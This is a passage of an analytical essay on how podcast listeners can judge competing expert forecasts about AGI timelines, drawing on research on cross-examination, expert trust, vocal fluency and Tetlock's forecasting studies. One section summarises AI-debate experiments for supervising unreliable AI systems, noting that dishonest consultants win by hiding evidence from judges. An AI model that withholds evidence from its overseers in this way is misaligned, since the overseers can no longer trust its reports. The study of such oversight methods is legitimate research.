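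Amodei's example used Anthropic's growth. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026 and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of computing power to match. But when the bills came due, revenue would be only $250 billion if it had grown fivefold a year, or $100 billion if the growth came a year late. Amodei said the company would go bankrupt even with revenue of $800 billion.

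Patel was not satisfied. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of computing power to run a country of actual human geniuses. If existing companies were slow to hire them, they could start their own, or work on better AI. Amodei's position seemed to him equally compatible with the view that trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. "That's just not my view," said Amodei, and he made a new prediction. He found it hard to see how there would not be trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. He also estimated that the industry would be running about 300 gigawatts of data centres in 2029, at $10 billion or more per gigawatt each year. That is at least $3 trillion a year, roughly the scale that Patel said the forecast called for.

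Amodei never admitted the mismatch that Patel alleged between his forecast and his conduct. Mowshowitz largely agreed with Patel. He thought Amodei was overconfident, and also more confident than his business decisions reflected. In his view, Amodei's predictions about the economy have never been consistent with his predictions about AI. But Mowshowitz also recognized that Anthropic's purchases of computing power are an imperfect guide to what Amodei believes. Anthropic may not have been able to buy as much as his forecast implied, because it was not clear that the chips were for sale, and lenders and investors would not have financed the purchase. A company that bought too much might also survive by reselling computing power, so the mistake need not be as fatal as Amodei claimed.

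The test is weaker than it first looks for another reason. Amodei's hunch gave even odds that the geniuses would arrive within about three years. He also said that a company that buys for 2027 goes bankrupt if they come in 2028. If both statements are right, a company that bet everything on his central guess would probably fail. Someone with the beliefs he described would therefore hold back, and so would someone who privately gave the same event 20%. Anthropic's purchases can show that Amodei wasn't certain of a date, but not which of those two odds he believed. The purchases are somewhat hard to reconcile with his other statement to Patel that he had "very high conviction" of getting there within a few years.

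### Corrections made after the recording

Sometimes a guest later amends a claim in writing, unprompted. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, did this after talking to Patel in October 2025. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world" with its sober view of progress towards AGI. According to the episode's title, AGI was still a decade away.

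In the recording, however, the decade referred to agents. Karpathy had said that the "year of agents" was more likely to be a decade, and Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy*, noticed that this depended on an unusual definition of "agent". Karpathy meant something almost like an employee or an intern you would hire. Willison used the word differently and had accepted 2025 as the year of agents only the day before.

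Karpathy's written follow-up mostly clarified whether his ten-year timeline should be taken as optimistic or pessimistic. He wrote that it was 5 to 10 times more pessimistic than what one hears at AI house parties or reads on Twitter, but very optimistic by any wider standard. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz inferred that the people around Karpathy must expect AGI in one or two years. Karpathy had made much the same comparison in the interview, telling Patel that he was actually optimistic and sounded pessimistic only because of what he saw on Twitter. That remark was easy to miss in a conversation of nearly two and a half hours, and the episode's title mentioned the decade but not the comparison. The follow-up still left unclear whether he expected AGI to arrive together with the employee-like agent or some time after it.

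After Patel's September 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, the doubt was whether Patel had understood him. Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an influential essay about the power of general methods that use more computation, but he is sceptical of language models. Five months later, Patel paraphrased Sutton's objection for Amodei. He warned first that he didn't know whether it was Sutton's perspective, then said that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. This version was clear enough for Amodei to answer, but only Sutton could have confirmed that it was his argument.

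### Does pressure make answers more accurate?

Courts have long used hostile questioning to expose error, and psychologists have tested whether it works. In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony*, Valentine and Maras (2011) showed 22 students a video of a staged theft. Some watched alone. Others watched in pairs and discussed it afterwards, unaware that they had seen slightly different versions. The students in pairs remembered the theft less accurately. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined all the students and tried to change their testimony on four points.

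Of the 22 students, 73% changed their answer on at least one of the four points, though nobody gave way on all of them. Accuracy fell by 26%. The students abandoned correct answers as well as incorrect ones, and by the end those who had watched alone were no more accurate than those who had been misled by a partner. The sample was small, and the barrister questioned everybody, which left no unquestioned group for comparison, so some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting over the four weeks.

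In a later online experiment, 151 cross-examined witnesses changed 53% of the answers they had first got wrong and 32% of those they had got right, so the questioning did pick out errors. But about 77% of their answers had been right at the start, so out of every 100 answers they corrected about 12 mistakes (0.53 × 23) and spoiled about 25 correct answers (0.32 × 77). A witness who gave way on a point had therefore probably been right the first time. The harm came mainly from confusing questions, such as those with a double negative, and hardly at all from leading ones. Witnesses who could tell at the outset which of their answers were shaky were more likely to benefit from the questioning.

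An AI researcher on a podcast probably abandons fewer correct claims than these witnesses did. The witnesses had to choose yes or no and seldom added anything, while Amodei could spend several minutes explaining what he had meant by 90% of the code. A guest has also usually thought about the subject for years. Still, the arithmetic applies to anyone who is right most of the time, so a listener who hears such a person back down shouldn't assume the second answer is better.

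### Does explaining a mechanism change minds?

Patel often applies a gentler kind of pressure by asking guests how something would happen. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues tested how this affects opinions about policies such as a flat tax or a cap on carbon emissions. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, then explained step by step how two of them work. Afterwards, their average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. The 87 who had also stated their positions beforehand became slightly more moderate, moving from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (extreme).

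In the second experiment, 47 people explained how a policy works and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing it. Only those who explained became more moderate. In the third, 92 people did one of these two tasks and could then give a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group. Among those with the strongest opinions, the ones who had explained a policy were less likely to donate than the ones who had listed reasons.

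These results have not held up well, so they give hosts little reason to ask only how something would work and never why the guest believes it. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two later attempts and records both as failures. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment with 306 people and then with 405, and the third with 343. None of the key effects was statistically significant. Walker and colleagues (2023) also found that lowering people's sense of understanding did not make them less extreme. Other researchers found that asking people for explanations moderated their opinions on issues they judge by consequences, but not on issues where they hold a value they refuse to trade away.

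Crawford and Ruscio did replicate one part of the original finding. After trying to explain a policy, people said they understood it less well than they had thought, but they kept their opinions. Amodei did much the same when he called the learning puzzle genuine but kept his predicted date. A host who asks for mechanisms can reasonably hope that guests will admit ignorance, but has much less reason to expect them to change their probabilities.

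### Does the concession last?

A guest may give way only because they can't think of a reply in time. A good test of a concession is therefore whether the guest's later writing and forecasts reflect it, when nobody is pressing them. To apply this test, a listener needs the original wording of the claim, the concession, and at least one later statement about the same event.

Erdil's narrowing seems to pass. His median in November 2026, as Patel reported it, was still for full automation, so he didn't make up "literally everything" on the spot. Karpathy's case shows that a view can also change for reasons unrelated to an interviewer. According to Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025, and two months later described them as "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". That is a far bigger change than anything in his clarification, but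 it concerns what the tools can do now, and he could have made it without changing his ten-year estimate.

The same check applies to the host's doubts. Patel told Amodei in February that the country of geniuses seemed hard to achieve and a long way off. By November, Patel was defending a forecast of superintelligence by 2030.

Amodei's next forecast about software will show whether he took his own clarification seriously. If he did, he will say whether he means lines of code or whole tasks, and at which companies. If he again gives only a percentage and waits until after the deadline to explain what it measured, what he told Patel was an excuse.

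## Can listeners tell from a debate which expert is right?

Most people who hear Kokotajlo and Erdil argue about AGI can't check for themselves how much a shortage of chips would slow down automated researchers. They have to decide which of two people to believe about a subject that both understand much better than they do. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/2-expert problem. He asked whether novices can have good reasons for trusting one expert over another without first becoming experts, and he listed five things they could go on:

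- the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what third parties think of their expertise, including any formal qualifications
- interests or biases that might distort what they say
- how often each of them has been right before

Goldman thought that novices can sometimes make a justified choice between experts, and that track records may be their best evidence. A debate mostly gives them the experts' arguments instead.

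### What the arguments can show

Goldman divided an expert's statements into esoteric ones, which a novice can't check, and exoteric ones, which a novice can. Erdil's claim that AI software has improved largely because researchers had more chips is esoteric. His claim that AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 became exoteric once that date arrived and anyone could test it.

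An argument can directly or indirectly give a novice a reason to believe its conclusion. It does so directly if the novice has good grounds for accepting the premises and can see that they support the conclusion. This is hard when the premises take specialist knowledge to assess and another expert disputes them. It does so indirectly when one expert argues better than the other, and the novice infers that this expert probably knows more and so is probably right.

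In Goldman's example of a debate, one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, while the other never rebuts anything. The novice doesn't know whether the rebuttals are any good, but the pattern is some evidence that the first expert knows the subject better.

The better arguer may simply have had more practice, and the more knowledgeable expert may still be wrong on this question. Goldman said he did not mean mere debating skill, though a novice may struggle to tell the difference. He considered quick, smooth answers a much weaker sign than a string of rebuttals, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound well informed when they aren't.

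Sometimes an argument goes unanswered only because nobody present thought of the rebuttal. Patel didn't challenge Kokotajlo's claim that fast AI copies would gain 250 years of experience in five years, so a listener counting rebuttals would decide that point in Kokotajlo's favor. Erdil would probably have brought up the shortage of chips if he had been there. An unanswered argument in a single-guest interview is therefore weaker evidence than one in Goldman's example, where an opposing expert had ample opportunity to answer.

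### When does agreement among experts count?

Listeners who can't judge the arguments often ask how many experts are on each side. Goldman used Bayes' rule to work out when counting experts helps. The rule compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose an expert has an 80% chance of predicting AGI by 2032 if it is coming by then, and a 40% chance of predicting it if it isn't. Her prediction doubles the odds (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2), so a listener who began at 50% should move to 67%. If a second, equally reliable expert independently reaches the same prediction, the odds double again and the listener should move to 80%.

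If the second expert only repeats what the first one said, the listener should stay at 67%. Goldman showed that the same is true of much less devoted followers. Call the claim H, and let X and Y stand for the first and second experts' believing it. Y then adds support only if

P(Y | X and H) > P(Y | X and not-H).

The second expert's agreement is evidence that the first is right only if the second is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If the second expert agrees 40% of the time in both cases, listeners can't learn anything about whether the first is right from whether the second agrees.

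Counting how many AI podcast guests agree on a timeline can mislead listeners. The guests study the same METR charts, have often worked together and can hear one another's interviews, and the hosts choose which of them to invite. Ten guests who give similar dates for AGI might provide only two or three independent judgements.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepted that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but denied that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argued that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers' opinions could count for something because followers choose whom to follow. If 20 careful researchers compared several forecasters and all adopted Kokotajlo's dates, their choice would be some evidence that Kokotajlo is reliable, even if none of them had made a forecast of their own. Their choice would add nothing for a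 listener who already knew exactly how reliable he was, but few listeners know that.

### Interests and track records

Goldman thought that if only one of the experts has a financial interest, evidence of it can justify trusting the other more. He cited Friedberg and colleagues, who compared published reports on new cancer drugs and found that 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

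Looking for conflicts of interest seldom helps listeners choose between the guests in an AGI debate, because most of them have something at stake. Amodei sells AI and forecasts that it will soon be extremely capable, which fits the usual suspicion that people predict what benefits them. But Erdil and Besiroglu had just founded a company to automate all work when they told Patel that this would take until the 2040s. Formal credentials don't help much either, because they distinguish these guests from the general public but rarely from each other.

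That leaves track records, because a novice who can't judge an expert's present answer may still be able to judge past ones. Goldman argued that a statement can be esoteric (novices can't check it) at one time and exoteric (they can) later. In 2000, ordinary people had no way of knowing whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to check by looking up. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude that this person has special knowledge without learning what it is.

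An astronomer can build up a record like this over many eclipses, but AGI will arrive only once, so a listener who waits for the result will learn little about who was the better forecaster. Patel reported odds of 20% for Erdil and 50% (rounded down) for Kokotajlo that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029. Suppose a listener starts out thinking the two are equally good forecasters. If it happens, the evidence favours Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 (0.5 ÷ 0.2), and the listener should be about 71% confident that he was the better one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), and the listener should be about 62% confident that Erdil was.

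Listeners can learn faster from a series of smaller forecasts, such as Amodei's about code or Erdil's about video games. But someone who predicts next year's software very well can still be poor at predicting when it will transform the economy.

### Do people sound more intelligent than they read?

The indirect route depends on judging how much a speaker knows. Schroeder and Epley (2015) found in *The Sound of Intellect* that this judgement changes a good deal when people hear someone's words instead of reading them.

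In one experiment, 18 business students at the University of Chicago each filmed a short pitch to the employer they most wanted to work for. Then 162 visitors to a Chicago museum each watched one of the videos, listened to the sound alone or read a transcript. The visitors rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the student seemed compared with the average candidate, on a scale from −5 to 5. The average was 0.91 among those who listened and −0.70 among those who read the same words. The transcribers had removed most of the "ums", so the "ums" can't explain the low ratings. Seeing the student as well as hearing them made no significant difference.

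In a second experiment, with 218 more visitors, Schroeder and Epley tested whether the students would have made a better impression by writing their pitches instead of speaking them. The average rating was 1.12 for the spoken pitches, 0.35 for the transcripts and 0.31 for pitches the students had written themselves.

When four actors read the written pitches aloud, the ratings rose from 1.37 to about 2.3, and readers with no acting experience produced a similar improvement. In another test, 39 professional recruiters who hired from the same business school gave the students an average of 5.63 out of 10 after listening and 3.65 after reading. They judged only three of the pitches, but their experience had not removed the effect. The students had not expected their voices to make a difference.

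These experiments show that people can come to think much better of a speaker without hearing a better argument. They don't show that listeners are worse judges than readers, because nobody measured how intelligent the students really were, and a voice may carry useful information about that.

When two experts speak in the same recording, both get this advantage. The comparison is less fair when a listener hears one expert and only reads the other. Marcus, for example, had to answer the podcasts in writing. If the effect extends to AI experts, he would have seemed less intelligent than the guests he was criticising even if his arguments were just as good.

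### Hearing someone you disagree with

Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, studied how listeners judge speakers they disagree with. They recorded six people with strong opinions on abortion, the war in Afghanistan, or country and rap music. Online participants watched, heard or read one of them, then rated the speaker on traits that people associate with being fully human. Some of these traits concerned thinking, such as being rational and sophisticated, and were rated from −3 to 3.

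Among the 178 participants who disagreed with the speaker or were neutral, the average score on the thinking traits was 0.63 for those who listened and 0.06 for those who read a transcript. Among the 118 who agreed, listening rather than reading made no significant difference.

In the second experiment, during the 2016 American presidential primaries, eight voters explained in speech and in writing why they supported their candidate, and 607 people judged them. Those who viewed the candidate unfavourably rated the voter's thinking at 0.71 after hearing the explanation and 0.19 after reading it. This time, ratings were also somewhat higher for speech among people who agreed. A third experiment, on the weekend before the general election, again found higher ratings for speech than for text among people who disagreed.

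Schroeder and colleagues also measured persuasion in the second experiment. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who disagreed with the voter gave an average of 2.49 after hearing the voter and 2.10 after reading. The difference is fairly small, and part of it may not be persuasion, because only two of the four questions were about how persuasive the message was and how much it had changed the participant's beliefs. The other two were about how hard the speaker had thought and how rational the speaker's beliefs were.

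This is an advantage of the spoken format, since people who think their opponents are stupid have little reason to listen to them. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may give Kokotajlo a fairer hearing on a podcast than on a website. But a fairer hearing doesn't help the listener choose between him and Erdil. In the first experiment, the benefit of a voice did not differ significantly between the three topics, and nothing suggests that only speakers who are right get it.

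All of these replications come from the same research group, so an independent test would be worth more than another one of theirs.

### Fluent speakers and the feeling of having learned

Listeners can also misjudge how much they have understood. In a pair of experiments published in 2013, students watched an instructor deliver the same short script either fluently or haltingly. Those who saw the fluent version rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, and thought they had learned more, but they had not learned significantly more. In the second experiment, students could then study the script for as long as they liked, and the fluent version had no significant effect on how long they studied.

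Later studies had similar results. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluency in online lectures can bias students' impressions of their own learning and of the instructor, but does not affect what they learn. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported a similar finding in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

These students were learning from one lecturer, not choosing between two, and nobody has shown that a fluent podcast guest makes listeners more confident about a date for AGI. Still, regular guests are practiced at explaining their views, and a listener can easily finish an episode feeling that the argument for 2027, or for 2045, is clear. The listener can quickly check this by writing down the argument's premises from memory, which may expose gaps, as explaining a policy did in Crawford and Ruscio's replications.

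### One expert or two?

The best evidence on whether listeners judge better after hearing two experts rather than one comes from research on supervising AI. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge who knows less than either. If lies are harder to defend than to expose, the judge should usually pick the right side.

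Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, published in 2023. A judge had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about a story the judge had not read. The experts could read the story and show the judge short quotations from it.

In the debates, one expert defended the right answer and another the wrong one. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single expert assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were also about a third shorter.

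Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in debates to the honest debater, who had missed something or argued badly. In the consultancies, 52% of the errors happened because the expert had kept relevant evidence from the judge. More skill should therefore help honest debaters avoid mistakes but make misleading consultants more dangerous.

In an earlier experiment in 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for both answers to similar questions. People who read one or two rounds of arguments did no better than people who read none. Michael's judges may have done better partly because they could question the debaters and decide when they had heard enough.

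Two studies in 2024 replaced the human debaters with language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues reported that human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate between models, compared with 60% with no help. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is encouraging because greater persuasiveness could have made them less accurate.

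Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as the judges too, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They added questions about mathematics, programming, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the researchers assigned the consultant a side at random. Debate also clearly beat letting the judge answer without advice, but only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On the other tasks, the results of that comparison were mixed.

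Developers have since replaced all the models in these two studies, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparison between one adviser and two is still useful, and in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues extended it to subjects on which people already have strong opinions. People judged factual claims about Covid-19 after hearing from either one AI adviser or two that disagreed. Debate improved accuracy by 10% overall compared with a single adviser, so it helped even people who already had a view. But the gain was about 15% for people with mainstream beliefs and only about 5% for people with sceptical beliefs, who most needed correcting.

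### How far does this apply to podcasts?

A single-guest interview resembles consultancy, and a joint debate resembles the debates in these experiments, but the match is imperfect even apart from the difference in subject. The judges in Michael's study asked their own questions, whereas a podcast audience depends on the host's. A well-prepared host can also supply some of what an opposing expert would, as Patel did when he raised METR's trend with Erdil and Besiroglu.

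The larger difference is that every question in the experiments had a known answer. This let the researchers count how often judges were right, which nobody can do yet for listeners who chose between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2045. It also meant that one of the two sides had to be correct. But if AGI arrives in 2036, a listener forced to choose between those dates will have had no correct option.

The judges could also rely on quotations from the story. Suppose the question is whether a ship's captain knew about a leak. The dishonest debater quotes the captain telling passengers that the ship is sound. The honest one quotes an earlier page, where the engineer shows him the water. The judge then has good reason to believe the captain knew, even without reading the story. There is no such page to quote about AGI timelines. Kokotajlo and Erdil can both quote METR's doubling time accurately and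 still disagree about whether the trend will continue and whether it measures the right thing.

Their disagreement looks more like Kenton's other tasks, in which the debaters reasoned better than the judge but had no hidden text to quote. On those tasks, judges who saw a debate were not reliably more accurate than judges who had no advice.

Finally, half the experts in Michael's debates were defending answers they knew to be wrong, whereas podcast guests generally believe what they say. A sincere guest has less reason to hide awkward evidence, which should make single-guest interviews less misleading than the consultancies, but a sincere guest who is wrong may be harder to catch. Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend. Judges were still persuaded by the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy, so debate's advantage doesn't depend entirely on forcing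 someone to lie.

We therefore can't assume that a joint debate makes listeners ten percentage points more accurate about AGI. It probably helps them judge the parts that someone can check, such as what a study measured, how the other guest defined AGI, or whether a guest left out an inconvenient result. An opposing expert is more likely than a host to notice these things. There is no comparable evidence that a debate helps listeners choose the better date.

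### What did the Munk Debate vote measure?

A few debates have appointed judges with money at stake, but organisers more often poll the audience. The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, polled its audience in Toronto in June 2023 on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke for the motion, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke against it.

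The audience voted before and after the debate. Support for the motion fell from about 67% to about 64%. Under the series' rules, Mitchell and LeCun won because opinion had moved towards them, although nearly two-thirds of the audience still agreed with Bengio and Tegmark.

The vote measured the net change in one audience's answers to a single question over one evening. We can't tell from it whether Mitchell and LeCun were right, or even what the voters believed about AI. The motion contained no date or probability, so someone who saw a 2% chance of catastrophe this century could have voted for it alongside someone who saw a 90% chance by 2030. The vote also had no direct bearing on timelines, because a voter could reject the motion while expecting AGI very soon, or support it while expecting AGI in 2070.

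It is also hard to tell whether the winners persuaded anyone. Suppose a tenth of the people on each side had switched for no good reason, perhaps because they were unsure to begin with. The motion would have lost 6.7 percentage points and gained 3.3, a net fall of 3.4, which is about the size of the swing that decided the debate. Scoring by the swing favours whichever side starts with fewer supporters, since it has fewer to lose and more to win over. The organisers could have allowed for this by publishing how many people switched in each direction. From the two totals alone, nobody can rule out that the two sides argued equally well.

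## How do the host and the choice of guests shape what is heard?

The organisers of the Munk Debates chose the motion, the four speakers and the scoring rule before the Toronto debate began. Podcast hosts similarly decide, often alone, whom to invite, how to introduce them, what to ask and what to call the episode. Any of these choices can change what a listener concludes about AGI timelines, even when every guest is honest.

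### What happens when a host restates a forecast?

Patel began the joint debate of November 2026 by saying he wouldn't exactly call it a debate, though he used the word in the title. He then introduced Kokotajlo as someone who believed that AI was "likely to kill us all within the next few years". Kokotajlo began his reply by rejecting this description. He claimed that unless the AI companies slow down substantially, within a couple of years people will probably lose control to misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their makers did not intend.

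Patel had dropped a condition and changed the outcome being predicted. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance of losing control if the companies don't slow down, no danger if they do, and a 50% chance that they will. The overall chance of losing control is then 35% (0.7 × 0.5). If everyone dies in half of those cases, the chance of that outcome is about 18%. This forecaster could fully agree with Kokotajlo's sentence and still think Patel's version clearly false.

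Erdil's forecast changed too, and nobody corrected it. He had put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10–20%. In the written summary of the episode, Patel reported Erdil's estimate as "around 20%" for an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The summary gives only the upper end of the range and shortens the period from three years to about 25 months. If the risk were spread evenly over the three years, 10–20% would become roughly 7–14% by the start of 2029. Patel wrote the summary after more than 80 minutes of conversation, so he may have been relying on something Erdil said later.

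The difference affects how much a listener should learn from the result. The arrival of such an AI before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo over Erdil as the better forecaster by 2.5 to 1 if Erdil's odds were 20%, but by 5 to 1 if they were really 10%.

Patel also wrote in the summary that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence "next year", in 2027. But Kokotajlo's opening answer was about an earlier step, the full automation of AI research. He thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would reach that step in 2027, and added that it might be 2028 or 2029. If "slightly more likely than not" means 55%, superintelligence in 2027 is more likely than not only if there is a more than 91% chance that it follows automated research within the same calendar year (0.5 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.91). Kokotajlo may believe that too, but his answer about research doesn't imply it.

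A host also decides which guest has to justify his view. Patel told the two men that he and Christiano had already explained why extreme superintelligence could come soon, then asked Erdil why he thought it unlikely. That made early arrival the starting point, and Erdil had to argue against it. When Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander in 2025, he had started from the opposite side and demanded extreme evidence for anything so strange.

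### Titles that state a conclusion

Far more people probably see an episode's title than listen to three hours of conversation. Patel's interview with Erdil and Besiroglu appears on Audible as "AGI is Still 30 Years Away". Neither guest gave that figure when Patel asked for a date. Erdil said 2045, which was 20 years away, and Besiroglu's date was four or five years sooner. Patel himself then asked why full automation of remote work would take "another 30" years. The 30 years in his title is 50% longer than Erdil's forecast and about twice as long as Besiroglu's. Patel's written introduction says "2045+", which makes 2045 look like the earliest date Erdil would accept rather than his central guess.

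Two weeks earlier, Patel had released the interview with Alexander and Kokotajlo. Metacast's *Dwarkesh Podcast* episode listing gives its full title as "2027 Intelligence Explosion: Month-by-Month Model". Someone who saw only the two episode titles would think the two sides were 28 years apart, at 2027 and 2055. Erdil's own date is 2045, which makes the gap 18 years, but his date is for the automation of all remote work, while 2027 is for the start of an intelligence explosion.

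The title of Patel's interview with Karpathy, "AGI is still a decade away," makes his estimate sound more like a finding. In the transcript, Karpathy bases it on a general intuition from about 15 years of watching people make predictions. "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me," he says. The title also applies the estimate to AGI, when he had been talking about agents. People reacted to it as a finding. Roytburg quotes the head of a prediction-market company, who wrote that if this interview didn't pop the AI bubble, nothing would.

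Patel titled his interview with Amodei "We are near the end of the exponential", quoting him. Amodei meant that AI was close to becoming his country of geniuses, but out of context the title could easily be taken to mean nearly the opposite, that progress is about to stop. StationLM's *AI Intelligence*, a third-party listing, gives what seems to be the same episode the title "The highest-stakes financial model in history", which would lead a reader to expect a conversation about spending.

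### The questions a host keeps asking

Patel has a long-standing interest in continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience on the job. Mowshowitz called him "remarkably obsessed" with it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. Mowshowitz also noted that Amodei mentioned catastrophic risks, but that there was "essentially no talk about alignment at all", alignment being the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

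The omission matters for timelines as well as for safety. One chapter of the November debate, about eleven minutes long, is about whether misalignment would slow down recursive self-improvement. A company that can't trust its automated researchers may have to spend time checking their work. People who listened to Amodei in February heard a lot about whether poor learning on the job might delay the geniuses, but almost nothing about whether the need to check their work might delay them too.

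Doom Debates consistently focuses on the probability of catastrophe. In November 2026 Shapira interviewed Prakash Narayanan, a technology optimist with nearly 60,000 followers on X, and called "What's your P(Doom)?" the most important question of the show. Narayanan answered "probably 0%", or maybe 5% at the high end. They reached a chapter called "Defining Doom" more than 17 minutes later. In the published introduction, Shapira gives Narayanan's figure as zero and separately mentions a 5% chance that people discard every human body for a silicon one by 2050. That may be the 5% Narayanan had in mind. If so, his answer depended on a definition of doom that nobody had yet given him.

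According to Shapira, Narayanan also expects recursive self-improvement by late 2027 and thinks it possible that no single human is as intelligent as today's AI. A host focused on timelines might have spent an hour on those two claims. But Shapira agreed with Narayanan about how fast the technology was advancing, so they argued mainly about what would happen afterwards. Listeners interested in dates should be careful with such agreement, because nobody present had a reason to test it.

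### Who is free to talk, and who gets the invitation?

The people who know most about the pace of research at the largest AI companies often can't discuss it. In January 2026, Patel wondered in *Hiring scouts to help me find guests* how far training a model on some tasks improves it at others, which bears directly on timelines. He wrote that his friends at the labs doing this training "obviously wouldn't tell me". For the September round table, he picked three friends at "openish" companies who could speak on the record.

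Some people at large companies still speak publicly. Erdil was working for Google DeepMind when he gave his odds in November. But a researcher in that position can more easily share a probability than the unpublished results behind it, and the results would help listeners more. Chief executives are freer to decide what to reveal, but they also have a product to sell. Outsiders cannot tell whether the missing evidence would support shorter or longer timelines, since a company may be hiding a breakthrough or a disappointment.

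Confidentiality can keep people out of public argument. Narayanan told Shapira that he posted nothing in public during almost 20 years in investment banking and private equity because he handled sensitive financial data. He started his X account, at first anonymously, when he was no longer bound by any confidentiality agreement.

Friendship affects the questions as well as the guest list. In *AMA*, a 2025 question-and-answer episode with the Anthropic researchers Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, Patel said that the three of them shared a group chat and often met in person. He told them that all the podcast's output came from them and a couple of other people "feeding me ideas". He was probably exaggerating out of generosity. Still, when a host's objection comes from the guest's own circle, a listener may mistake it for an outsider's check on the guest. Goldman's problem with counting experts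 who are not independent applies to the host too.

Patel does not choose guests mainly for their fame. He told Bricken and Douglas that he asks himself whether he would enjoy spending one to two weeks reading everything a person has written, and that he turns down most of the influential people who ask to come on. His most popular guest was Sarah Paine, a historian little known to the public before he interviewed her.

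Patel selects for a willingness to speculate. His advertisement for scouts to find guests asked for deep experts who could connect their field to all kinds of other questions. He turns down most people who pitch important but "self-contained" research. He praised the geneticist David Reich for qualifying his claims and then giving "hot takes" anyway, which Patel called very important. His reason is a good one. He thinks academics often deliberately hide this ability in their published work, so it comes out only in conversation.

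The same preference could distort a listener's picture of AGI timelines. A researcher who has studied chip supply for years might think AGI could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2070, with no idea how to narrow that range. This view may be very reasonable, but it gives a host little material for a three-hour interview.

### Are the experts in demand less accurate?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about 20 years collecting forecasts from 284 experts in politics, academia, business and journalism, as he explained in WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. The expert divided ten points among them according to how likely he or she thought each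 one was, and Tetlock later compared these probabilities with what happened.

The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same. Dan Gardner and Tetlock say in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that style of thinking separated the better forecasters from the worse ones, while qualifications and political ideology did not. The experts Tetlock called hedgehogs, after an ancient Greek saying that the hedgehog knows one big thing, explained most events with a single theory and were unusually confident. Those he called foxes drew on many ideas, often said "however", and forecast better.

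Phipps (2010) quotes Tetlock's conclusion that the media were more attracted to the experts who did worse on his measures of good judgement, the "hedgehogs". Menand's *Everybody's an Expert* reports Tetlock's finding that experts in demand were more overconfident than colleagues who received little public attention.

Most producers prefer guests who make dramatic predictions. Tetlock's example, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, is that they would book an expert who confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia within a couple of years over one who describes the forces on both sides and thinks change is unlikely. Yet dramatic predictions had a poor record. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reported that optimists gave an average probability of 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists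 gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time.

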